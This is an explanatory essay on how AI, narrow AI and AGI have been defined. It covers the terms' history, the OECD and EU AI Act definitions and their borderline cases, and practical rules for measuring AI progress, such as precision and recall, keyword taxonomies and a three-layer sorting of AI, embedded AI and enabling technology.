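# Defining AI, narrow AI and AGI for monitoring and forecasting AI progress

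## What AI, narrow AI and AGI mean, and what monitoring is

Measurements of artificial intelligence (AI) vary widely depending on what people count as AI. Rewording one question in a US survey raised the measured share of firms using AI from about 10% to about 17%. Four methods of finding AI patents agree on under 2% of the patents.

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, and the term also refers to the machines themselves. Governments mostly prefer a definition whose core is shared by the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries: an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. Artificial general intelligence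 (AGI) roughly means AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, though *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions from 1997 onwards. AI monitoring is the regular measurement of how the technology develops, spreads and affects people. The European Commission and academic projects such as Stanford University's AI Index do this.

### Where the three terms came from

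The term "artificial intelligence" began as the name of a summer project. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College. It was based on the conjecture that any feature of intelligence can, in principle, be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposal lists seven topics, including language, abstraction, self-improvement and "neuron nets", the ancestors of the neural networks in today's chatbots, but it contains no definition that would let a reader decide whether a given program counts as AI.

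The proposal names four aims: getting machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. It predicts a significant advance on at least one of these if a well-chosen group works on them for a summer. That is more modest than the view described in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), which says John McCarthy, the first of the four proposers, expected machines with general human abilities within a few months. Some people at the workshop preferred the name "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence", according to Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*.

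Over the following decades most researchers turned to single problems such as chess or medical diagnosis. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future, called the results "narrow AI". *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes his definition from Forbes magazine: machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". He contrasted it with "strong AI", which would have the full range of human intelligence. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) dates the term "narrow AI" to 2005, but it is probably older, because Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he considered Kurzweil's pairing of "strong" and "narrow", among other options, when he needed a book title in about 2002.

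Kurzweil's definition of narrow AI sets a performance standard that later users have mostly dropped. A translation program that performs worse than a person fails his test, even though it does only one thing and nobody would call it general. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, define narrow AI as programs that show intelligence in one specialised area. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) adds that a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure such a system when the context or task changes a little. Breadth is the part of the definition worth keeping for counting systems, because a monitor can then record performance separately.

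The book that needed a title was a collection that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, two AI researchers, were editing on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI". Goertzel gave that up because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with a research institute in California. "Strong AI" would not do either. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the people who had built Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence". (The book came out in 2007; Goertzel's own account has 2005.)

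Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase before Legg did. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races, he wrote of "advanced artificial general intelligence". He meant systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine and planning a battle. He wrote that such systems need not be conscious.

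Gubrud's machines run factories and fly aircraft, but much later usage of "AGI" leaves out physical work. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with physical objects, and came to cover what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. That is an easier target, so anyone comparing an old AGI forecast with a recent one has to check which definition each one uses.

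Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research when the term "AGI" spread and is now a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, objects to it. She calls it a pejorative that split researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on limited aims, although many of those aims, such as game-playing, later helped to advance the field. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) gives her some support, because it sets its subject apart from "run-of-the-mill" AI research and its opening chapter argues that AGI is the proper primary focus of the field. Goertzel's reasons for rejecting "Real AI" and "weak AI" suggest that he did not intend the insult, but Bryson is objecting to the term's effect. Someone who had tracked progress in those years by counting papers that used the term "AGI" would have measured the growth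 of one small community and missed the research on machine translation that led to today's language models.

The terms "narrow AI" and "AGI" also leave out systems that fall between them. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) classifies every existing system, including large language models, as "undoubtedly" narrow, because it defines AGI as having consciousness and emotions and counts everything else as narrow. "Undoubtedly" is too strong. A model that translates, writes programs and answers questions on law does not perform a small family of tasks in any ordinary sense, even if it falls short of AGI.

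### How AI relates to its neighbours

AI developed largely as a branch of computer science, the study of computation and the machines and programs that carry it out. Machine learning is the best-known branch of AI. A programmer supplies examples or a score to maximise, rather than writing out rules, and the system adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples or score well. AI also includes methods that need not involve learning. *AI as IA* (2025) lists search, logic programming, expert systems (collections of if-then rules supplied by specialists) and control engineering in robotics alongside machine learning.

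Big data means datasets too large or too fast-moving for ordinary tools. Machine learning often depends on them, but a firm can store a billion sales records and add them up without using machine learning. Robotics is the building of machines that sense and move. Some robots use AI, but others, such as a welding arm that repeats one fixed path, do not.

A self-driving car belongs to all of these categories at once. The cameras, motors and steering are robotics. The model that recognises cyclists is machine learning, trained on big data recorded by a whole fleet. The planner that searches among possible paths may involve no learning, but it still counts as AI on the list in *AI as IA*. The database that logs each trip is ordinary computing. A monitor could reasonably count the car as one AI system, as several, or as a robot with AI in it, and these choices give different totals. Official practice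 leans towards the last option. The European Commission's *AI WATCH. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats robotics in the broad sense as a neighbouring domain in which its searches should pick up applications of AI.

### The AI effect

Kurzweil's examples of narrow AI in 2005 included software that routes phone calls and e-mails, lands aircraft and diagnoses heart disease. He remarked that all of it had been research a couple of decades earlier. Few people today would say that a phone call involves AI. People stop calling a technique AI once it works reliably and becomes routine, which is known as the AI effect. The same happened with route-finding and software that reads printed text.

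The effect does limited harm to a count for a single year, but it biases a long series because the category keeps losing its oldest and most widespread members. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 firms in 2005, and another 1,000 in 2025, whether they use AI. In 2005, 100 firms have route-planning software, think of it as AI and answer yes. In 2025, 600 firms have such software but none thinks of it as AI, so only the 150 of them that also use a chatbot answer yes. The survey shows AI use rising from 10% to 15%, while a constant definition that covers both kinds of software would show it rising from 10% to 60%.

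People can also apply the label "AI" too broadly. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* proposes the name "Zeitgeist AI" for the habit of calling everything AI, even when it involves little or no AI. If another 200 firms in the invented survey had renamed their ordinary reporting software "AI", the 2025 figure would be 35%, and readers could not tell why from the answers. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, because the AI effect works slowly as techniques age, while relabelling comes and goes with fashion.

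One remedy is to ask about named uses and keep the list fixed. But a fixed line becomes outdated when technology moves fast, as it did with US export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. The controls began with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second, and Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that officials had to update it six times within a decade. Any definition will eventually need revising. An overlap, a period that the monitor measures under both the old and new definitions, protects the series by letting readers see how much of a jump is a series break (caused by a change of definition or method) and how much reflects real change.

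### Monitoring, forecasting and the five kinds of indicator

Monitoring measures what has happened, while forecasting assigns probabilities to what may happen next. Forecasters usually start from the data series that monitors produce, so faults in those series affect their forecasts. In the invented survey, extending the measured trend gives expected growth in AI use of a quarter of a percentage point a year, whereas the constant definition gives two and a half points.

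A definition for forecasting AGI needs an end point that everyone will recognise, while one for monitoring needs measures of the progress made so far. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, thought that testing for the end point might be relatively straightforward, but that measures of partial progress remained controversial. His examples of end-point tests included the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation, and a robot graduating from university. He was probably too hopeful about the Turing test, since his own earlier chapter with Pennachin noted that some theorists do not accept it as sufficient.

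An indicator is a quantity tracked over time as a sign of AI progress. Indicators fall into five kinds. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports on a 2019 workshop where the AI Index brought together more than 150 specialists, and shows where each kind causes problems.

- Inputs are what goes into AI: money, skilled people, data, chips, and training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Money is among the easier ones to count, but Dan Rock of MIT warned that AI has high fixed costs and low marginal ones, so investment may not reflect value.
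- Research output means papers, patents and citations. These series have dates and countries attached, which makes them convenient, and they depend on where the field's boundary runs. Murdick and colleagues, whom the Institute for Law & AI cites, found that the definition of "AI research" affects the metrics by which people judge which country is ahead.
- Capabilities are what systems can do, usually in the form of scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems. A team can fit its system too closely to one benchmark and so overstate its progress. Researchers also abandon easy benchmarks for harder ones, which makes it difficult to follow progress over long periods.
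- Adoption is how many people and firms use AI. Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers count job advertisements that ask for AI skills, or mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors. The second of these measures talk, and is wide open to Zeitgeist AI. One participant asked what an AI company even is: one that makes AI tools, one that uses them, or both.
- Effects are changes in productivity, wages, jobs, safety and so on. They matter most to the public and they come last, because organisations take a long time to change how they work.

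Because of that delay, the economist Susan Athey, who opened the workshop, recommended looking for short-term measures that predict long-term outcomes well. The delay also means that the five kinds of indicator can show different trends in the same year without any of them being wrong. For example, investment can double while productivity stays flat. Nobody can check the claim that "AI progress is accelerating" until the speaker says which kind of indicator they mean.

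### Operational definitions, precision and recall

An operational definition gives a procedure that lets two people sort the same cases the same way, such as "a paper counts as AI if its title or abstract contains any term on this list". "Machines that think" doesn't qualify because it gives no such procedure. The European Commission built its own operational definition from a short taxonomy and a list of keywords, after running language-processing software over a large body of AI literature and analysing 55 key documents that contained definitions.

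Two people can follow the same search procedure exactly and both retrieve the wrong papers. To measure the error, a monitor compares the results with a set of cases that specialists have judged by hand. Precision is the share of retrieved items that belong to the category. Recall is the share of items in the category that the search retrieved. Suppose a library holds 1,000 papers, and specialists who read all of them judge 100 to be about AI. A short search for "neural network" also retrieves papers on the biology of brains. A longer search adds "learning", "robot" and "data".

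| Search | Papers retrieved | Of these, truly AI | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 60 | 60/80 = 75% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Long | 300 | 95 | 95/300 = 32% | 95/100 = 95% |

Which search is better depends on the purpose. The long one is acceptable for someone who will read every result and remove the false hits, but not for someone who will publish the raw total, because 300 is three times the true figure. Precision is also much easier to check than recall. Checking precision takes only a sample of the results, whereas checking recall means looking for AI papers among everything the search did not return, which takes a lot of reading in a database of millions.

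The two measures together determine the raw count:

$$\text{retrieved} = \text{truly AI} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

For the short search, this gives 100 × 0.60 / 0.75 = 80. When precision and recall are equal, the total is exactly right even if both are low. At 50% each, for example, the search returns 100 papers, but half of them are wrong. Two searches can therefore return the same number of papers with almost none in common.

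If precision and recall stay constant, the count grows at the true rate even if the count itself is too high or too low. Suppose the number of AI papers doubles to 200, but many authors switch from "neural network" to "language model", so the short search's recall falls from 60% to 30% while its precision stays at 75%. The search still returns 200 × 0.30 / 0.75 = 80 papers, so the published series stays flat while the number of papers doubles. A monitor who checked precision and recall only at the start would miss this. Monitors need to repeat the check on a fresh hand-read sample every year or two, and whenever the field's vocabulary shifts.

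## Choosing a definition of AI that can be applied

The specialists who check a search by hand need a definition of AI before they start. Definitions of AI come in four main kinds.

- A definition by likeness to humans compares the machine with a person. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, described AI in 1969 as the science of making machines do what would require intelligence in people. Anyone can understand this, but long division requires intelligence in people, so on a literal reading a pocket calculator is AI.
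- A definition by technique names methods, such as machine learning. Developers can check it against their design documents. It goes out of date when researchers invent a new method.
- A definition by function describes what a system does with its input, whatever the method. The OECD's definition is of this kind. It survives changes of technique, but it tends to let in a lot of ordinary software.
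- A definition by subfields and keywords lists the parts of the field and the words that people in each part use. A computer can apply it to millions of documents. It gives no verdict on a system that nobody has described in writing.

Legislators sometimes combine different kinds of definition. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, quotes a definition from the US Congress's defence authorisation act for 2019. It has five alternative parts, ranging from systems designed to "think or act like a human" to "a set of techniques, including machine learning". A system only has to meet one part to qualify, so the definition is at least as broad as its broadest part.

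### How researchers and policymakers define AI

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) compares the definitions that AI researchers prefer with those in policy documents. It uses a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook that classifies definitions by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether they measure machines against humans or against an ideal of correct reasoning and success at a set task.

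In a first survey of 98 researchers, 18 wrote their own definition, and 72% of those used the ideal standard. That figure is unreliable because the two people who classified the 18 answers initially agreed on only 56% of them. A second survey asked 86 researchers to choose between example definitions, and 65% chose one that used the ideal standard. The team then read 40 policy documents from governments, non-governmental organisations and companies. In these documents, 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' definitions. The surveys relied on volunteers from mailing lists, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight, but the gap between researchers and policy documents appears under each method.

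Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by its likeness to humans would draw regulators towards hypothetical future machines and away from software already in use. Language models have since weakened that argument, because a chatbot that writes essays fits such a definition very well, but it still holds for less conspicuous systems. The team asked the researchers in the first survey whether six devices rely on AI, without defining the term. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, got 93% agreement, automated licence-plate readers 80%, and software that compares police booking photos 74%. Infrared cameras got 11% and binoculars none. Only the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, split the group, with 60% in favour. Earlier research by members of the team had found that city employees did not regard licence-plate readers or photo-comparison software as AI, so a city that asked its departments to list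 their AI systems would probably have missed both.

The researchers agreed more readily about most of these devices than about definitions. Someone monitoring AI progress can therefore test a proposed definition on cases where specialists already agree, and reject it if it conflicts with their judgment.

### Schuett's six requirements

Schuett, a legal scholar, derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law and from good drafting practice. The definition must not cover cases that need no regulation or miss cases that do. It must be precise enough that people can clearly tell whether a case falls under it. Non-experts should be able to understand it. Courts and firms should be able to apply it with little effort, using information they normally have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

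The first two requirements closely resemble precision and recall, but Schuett measures the requirements against the purpose of the regulation rather than a specialist's view of what AI is.

Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI fail the first three requirements. One popular definition covers systems that "achieve goals in the world", which includes many harmless game-playing programs. It leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal, even though regulators should worry about such a car. Other definitions refer to human intelligence, whose meaning has long been disputed. Schuett considers it debatable whether existing definitions are understandable and practicable. He finds that they clearly meet only the flexibility requirement, since some have lasted for decades.

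Schuett proposes dropping the word "AI" from the scope of a regulation and naming the sources of risk instead: how a system is made, what people use it for, and what it can do. His example is a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (learning from examples that people have labelled with the right answer). He concedes that none of the three descriptions is enough alone. Industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, but their risks differ greatly. To the objection that courts routinely deal with vague terms, Schuett replies that some terms are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving the definition to judges only gives them the same problem.

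This is persuasive for a regulator concerned with a particular harm. It is less useful to a statistical office measuring how fast AI as a whole is spreading, because no single risk defines the category. Such an office still has to define AI, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) offers a test that works for both regulation and measurement: each element of a definition should correspond to something people can observe or document, such as a learning process.

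### The OECD and EU definition in seven elements

The OECD (2024) published a memorandum explaining the revised definition of an AI system that its member countries had approved in November 2023. The 2019 version covered machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The revision adds "content" to the list of outputs, which covers programs that write text or draw pictures. It also allows for implicit objectives and adds the verb "infers".

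The EU's AI Act now defines AI in nearly the same words as the OECD, but its 2021 draft defined AI as software built with any technique listed in an annex. In a revision of his paper, Schuett called the term "AI" in that draft an "empty shell", because what the draft covered depended mainly on that annex and another listing high-risk uses. The final Act's definition has no list of techniques. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, its drafters deliberately aligned the wording with the OECD's. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* also uses the OECD definition, so a monitor who adopts it can quote the same sentence in the EU and the US.

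The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the Act's definition into seven elements. The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Under the seven elements, an AI system

1. is machine-based;
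2. operates with some degree of autonomy;
3. may adapt after deployment;
4. has explicit or implicit objectives;
5. infers from its input how to generate outputs;
6. produces outputs of the listed kinds, such as predictions or decisions;
7. can influence a physical or virtual environment through those outputs.

A spreadsheet cell that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's meets six elements of the definition, and only the word "infers" can exclude it. The cell runs on a machine. It has enough autonomy, because the European Commission accepts any system that takes manually entered data and generates an output that no person controlled or exactly specified. Adaptation is optional, so the cell doesn't need it. The objective, a forecast, can be implicit. The output is a prediction, and it influences a physical environment if someone turns up the heating because of it.

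In machine learning, "inference" usually means running a finished model on new input. The European Commission uses the word more broadly to include how developers built the system. By its definition, a system infers if they built it with machine learning or with "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from facts and rules that people have encoded. Software that only executes rules written entirely by people does not infer. The OECD explains its own definition in much the same way, naming machine learning and knowledge-based approaches as the typical techniques. Both definitions are worded in terms of what a system does but depend on the technique used to build it, so anyone who applies them has to find out how a system was made.

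### Six cases

The six cases below run from a clear yes to a clear no. The last is an agent, a language model connected to tools such as a web browser so it can carry out a task in several steps.

| System | Verdict under the guidelines | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled e-mails | AI | It learned from examples |
| Expert system for medical diagnosis | AI, though one passage points the other way | It draws conclusions from encoded specialist knowledge |
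| Chess program that uses minimax search | Not AI | It applies predefined rules and needs no learning from data |
| Logistic regression | Not AI when it serves to improve or speed up optimisation; otherwise disputed | "Basic data processing" |
| Spreadsheet average | Not AI | It follows fixed instructions |
| Language-model agent | AI | The model learned from text, and the agent produces content and decisions |

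The verdict on the agent combines what the European Commission writes about language models with what it writes about automated decisions, and it seems unlikely that anyone would dispute it. The spam filter is just as clear if one knows how it works. A filter that blocks messages containing any of 200 words typed in by an employee would fall outside the Act's definition, because a person wrote all its rules. The two filters look the same to the office worker whose mail they sort, so office workers can't answer a survey about AI in the Act's sense without information that only the supplier has.

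Expert systems are harder to classify because people write all their if-then rules, and the Act excludes systems that rest on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The most likely reason to count them as AI anyway is that they chain their rules. Suppose one rule links fever and a stiff neck to suspected meningitis, and another links suspected meningitis to an urgent spinal tap. The program can then recommend a spinal tap for a patient with fever and a stiff neck, although nobody wrote a rule linking the two directly. But a payroll program also applies one human-written rule to the result of another, and the guidelines don't specify how many steps count as inference. They describe early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, but elsewhere mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how those differ.

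Chess produces a plainer contradiction. A minimax program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, and so on to a set depth, and then scores each final position with a formula that people wrote. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose move A leads to a score of +5 or −3, depending on the reply, and move B leads to +1 or 0. The value of the position is

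$$\max\{\min(5,-3),\ \min(1,0)\} = \max\{-3,\,0\} = 0,$$

so the program plays B. No programmer wrote a rule to play B in that position. The program worked it out from the rules of chess and the scoring formula, which looks very much like inference from encoded knowledge. The European Commission itself includes "search and optimisation methods" in its list of logic- and knowledge-based techniques (paragraph 39). Nine paragraphs later it puts minimax chess among the systems outside the definition, on the ground that such a program can assess positions without learning from data. But expert systems don't learn from data either, and the Act treats knowledge-based methods as a separate route into the category.

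If this exclusion stands, Deep Blue was probably not AI when it beat Kasparov. A self-driving car's path planner may also search without learning, and whether it counts as AI depends on which paragraph one reads. Replacing the chess program's hand-written scoring formula with one learned from old games would make the program AI, even though its search stays the same.

### Age and performance as tests

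Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

Software finds the weights $b_0$ to $b_n$ by fitting them to past cases, which is machine learning by the usual textbook definition. The same formula describes a neural network with a single unit.

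The European Commission nevertheless names linear and logistic regression in its passage on systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods". It accepts that such systems can infer, but says that they do not go beyond basic data processing and that long-established use could be a sign of this (paragraph 42). It later excludes any system whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could match, even if the system technically uses machine learning.

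*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a statement by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights organisation, raises three objections. First, ICCL argues that the exclusion covers logistic regression only where it helps an optimisation run better. The Act would therefore still cover a regression that helps decide who gets public assistance, because it is part of the decision-making itself. Second, the Act's recital 12 describes AI as going beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL argues that any one of the three should be enough. It thinks the Commission contradicts this by accepting that a method infers but excluding it anyway. Third, ICCL calls the appeals to age and performance strange, since neither has anything to do with how a system works. The July version of the guidelines still contains every passage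 that ICCL quoted.

There are good reasons to exclude simple software from the definition. Recital 12 requires a line between AI and simpler traditional software, and a law that covered every calculation of average sales would fail Schuett's test by covering too much. Excluding it also helps with monitoring, because if averaging numbers in a spreadsheet counts as AI, nearly every firm already uses AI, and a measure of adoption that starts close to 100% cannot show its spread.

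On logistic regression, though, ICCL has the better argument. The European Commission points out that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, because its duties apply to prohibited, high-risk and certain other listed uses. Counting a harmless regression as AI therefore places little or no burden on its owner, whereas excluding one used to decide benefit claims removes it from the Act's scope.

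Read literally, the performance test can also count a program as AI in one place but not in another. Suppose two shops buy the same forecasting program. It predicts sales no better than last month's average in a shop where demand hardly varies, but much better in a shop where demand swings with the weather. Only the second shop's program would count as AI. A monitor would therefore need the accuracy of a simple baseline for every installation before it could count AI systems.

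The age test damages a long series most, because it turns the AI effect into a rule. In a hypothetical economy, new AI methods appear in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020. Each method runs in 100 systems five years after it appears, in 300 after 15 years, and in 400 from the 25th year on. One monitor adds new methods to its list and never removes any. Another drops a method once it is more than 20 years old. A third decides in 2025 which methods are still young enough to count, and recalculates the earlier years using only those.

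| Year | Cumulative list | Age test applied each year | 2025 age test applied to all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2005 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 2015 | 800 | 400 | 100 |
| 2025 | 1,200 | 400 | 400 |

The true number of systems triples between 2005 and 2025. Although all three monitors applied their rules correctly, the second reports no growth over those twenty years, and the third reports that AI began some time after 2005 and then quadrupled in a decade. The Commission offers age only as a possible indication, and a court may never give it much weight, but a statistical office that copied it would report the figures in one of the two right-hand columns.

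Averages, regressions and neural networks are all models fitted to data, with no natural boundary between them. An average has one parameter, the number that minimises the squared error. Any boundary is therefore a convention, and a useful convention is one that people can check and that gives the same answer every year. For example, a definition could count a system as a learning system if software fitted its weights for two or more inputs to data. This rule would include logistic regression and exclude averages in both 1995 and 2025. Search and rule-based systems need a separate rule.

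### A definition built for monitoring

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, set up AI Watch in 2018 to follow AI across Europe. It needed a taxonomy and keyword list that could be used to find the firms, laboratories and universities active in AI. It began from a definition by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which describes systems that perceive their environment, interpret data, reason and choose actions to reach a goal. The Commission chose this definition for its completeness but acknowledged that it may be too technical for some audiences.

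The taxonomy has five core domains: reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception. Three more domains cut across these and cover systems that combine several abilities (including robots and automated vehicles), AI sold as a service, and ethics and philosophy. A regulator has no use for the ethics and philosophy domain, since a paper on the ethics of AI is not an AI system, but someone monitoring the field may well want to know who is writing such papers. The domains overlap by design. A paper on deep learning for image recognition belongs under both learning and perception, so adding up the subdomain totals would count it twice.

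To build the keyword list, the JRC's researchers searched Scopus, a database of scientific publications, for articles from 2005, 2009 and 2017 that mentioned "artificial intelligence" in the title, keywords or abstract. To catch papers that never use the phrase, they also included the other articles from the 137 specialised journals where those articles had appeared. This gave them 25,600 papers with 57,850 different keywords. They took the 300 most frequent keywords of each year, removed the generic ones, and added common terms from companies' descriptions of their business.

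They also ran a topic model, which groups documents by words that tend to occur together, on about 64,000 records of research and industrial activity. It found six themes: machine learning, computer vision, language processing, automated vehicles, robotics and AI services. Frequency counts had favoured topics that were active in the sampled years, so outside specialists who reviewed the combined list asked for areas that these sources had captured poorly. The researchers then added terms for knowledge representation and reasoning, which includes expert systems, and for AI ethics.

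The finished list has two classes of keyword. Terms such as "deep learning" and "face recognition" count by themselves. People also use terms such as "classification", "clustering" and "industrial robot" outside AI, so these count only alongside a term from the first class.

This definition classifies the six cases differently. "Expert system" is a keyword. Minimax chess belongs to the field because searching is a subdomain of planning, but "minimax" is not a planning keyword, so a keyword search would miss a paper that used no other listed term. "Logistic regression" is not a learning keyword, and "language model" is neither a learning nor a communication keyword. Leaving out "language model" was reasonable in February 2020, but a monitor who used the same list today would have to find work on language models through related terms such as "chatbot" and "deep learning".

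The JRC expected this and planned to repeat the procedure as the field changed. It sampled three separate years partly to keep once-important terms that had fallen out of use, which is the opposite of what the age test does. *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, published in October 2021, extended the collection of definitions to that year and included the legal definition from the draft AI Act. The JRC kept its own operational definition alongside the legal one because it still needed to set the boundaries of the field it was measuring. The new edition also describes other ways to divide the field for studies that need them, including by family of algorithm, by the cognitive ability a system reproduces and by economic sector.

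### Choosing by purpose

A monitor can get from a purpose to a working definition in five steps.

1. Write down who will use the figure and which error would hurt them more. A regulator looking for dangerous systems should accept some false alarms. An office that publishes a growth rate needs errors that stay the same size from year to year.

2. Choose the kind of definition that fits the available evidence. For a rule about a known harm, Schuett's combination of technique, use and capability is the best of those described here. The OECD wording suits an inventory of systems, if the people who compile it can see how each system was built. For documents in a database, use a taxonomy with keywords. Respondents to a business survey know what they use software for and seldom know how it works, so they need short descriptions in plain words; the European Commission itself recommends less specialised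 definitions for that purpose. Likeness to humans is a poor basis for counting today's systems, but it becomes hard to avoid in forecasts about AGI.

3. Turn every vague element into a rule about something a person can look up, and settle the borderline cases in writing. The six in the table are a fair start. Remove any rule that depends on how old a method is, how fashionable it is or how well it performs against something else.

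4. Have two people sort the same cases separately. Suppose they sort 50, each labels 40 of them as AI, and they agree on 46, or 92%. Two people who labelled 80% of cases as AI at random would already agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.75$$

   The four disputed cases matter more than the score. If all four turn on the same word, that word needs a better rule.

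5. Publish the definition with a version number, the list of settled cases and a date for the next review. At each review, add new methods and keep the old ones, and measure at least one period under both versions.

Some signs of a badly chosen definition appear only after counting begins. A system may change category although nobody has altered it, which usually means that the rules again depend on age or relative performance. The measured share may be too close to 0% or 100% to show change. Or the people applying the definition may keep asking its author for rulings, which means they are relying on unwritten judgments that will be lost when the author leaves.

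## Separating AI from robotics, big data and the rest of computing

A definition lets a monitor decide whether a piece of software is AI. But most AI software is part of something larger, such as a car or a factory robot, and runs on chips and in data centres that are also used for other work. The monitor has to decide separately how much of all this to count, and that choice can make a total many times larger or smaller.

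### A sorting rule with three layers

Under this rule, the monitor sorts items into core AI, products with embedded AI, and enabling technology by asking three questions in order and stopping at the first yes.

1. Does the item meet the working definition of AI, and would little of use remain without the part that meets it? Then it is core AI. A chatbot belongs here, because without its language model it is an empty text box.
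2. Does the item contain a part that meets the definition, although a working product would remain without that part? Then it is a product with embedded AI. Whoever sorts the item must be able to name the part and what it does.
3. Do AI systems depend on the item, although no part of it meets the definition? Then it is enabling technology.

An item that gets three noes is outside AI.

| Item | Layer | Reason |
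|---|---|---|
| Language model | Core AI | It is the part that infers |
| Word processor with a writing assistant | Embedded AI | People can still type without the assistant |
| Robot arm that finds parts with a trained vision model | Embedded AI | Without the model the arm can still repeat a fixed path |
| Graphics chip | Enabling technology | It does arithmetic for any program |
| Database of labelled photographs | Enabling technology | Developers train models on it, but it infers nothing |
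| Robot arm that only repeats a fixed path | Outside | It follows stored instructions |
| Dashboard of monthly sales | Outside | It adds and displays |

A self-driving car with a steering wheel is a product with embedded AI, since a person could drive it if the learned parts failed.

A data centre is harder to classify if its operator uses a learned model to control the cooling. Under a literal reading of the second question, the whole building would count as a product with embedded AI, and its full cost would go in that category. To prevent this, the monitor should classify the smallest part that has its own price or record. The cooling software then counts as AI, and the building stays under enabling technology.

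The same precaution applies to any indicator measured in money. Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars at €40,000 each, and driver-assistance software accounts for €1,000 of each price. AI sales are €100 million if the monitor counts only the software and €4 billion if it counts the whole car. In a count of products, however, a car with AI is one item whatever its price.

The rule will become less useful over time. Once every new phone contains a face-recognition model, the share of new phones with embedded AI stays at 100%, even if phones do more with AI each year. When a category approaches 100%, monitors have to switch to counting functions, such as how many tasks on a fixed list of twenty a phone performs with AI.

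### Why many robots contain no AI

ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Actuated" means moved by motors or other drives. The robot includes its control system, so the definition covers software as well as hardware. The draft of the next edition that ISO has put before its members keeps the core definition unchanged.

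This definition requires a robot to have some autonomy, but not to learn or infer. The EU's definition of an AI system requires both some autonomy and inference, and many industrial robots have autonomy but don't infer. For example, a technician guides a paint-spraying arm through the positions it needs, and the controller stores the angle of each joint and replays the sequence thousands of times. If a joint should be at 90 degrees and its sensor reads 88, the controller increases the current to the motor, using a formula an engineer set in advance. If a worker steps through a light beam, the arm stops. The arm does all this without a person's help, but people wrote every rule it follows.

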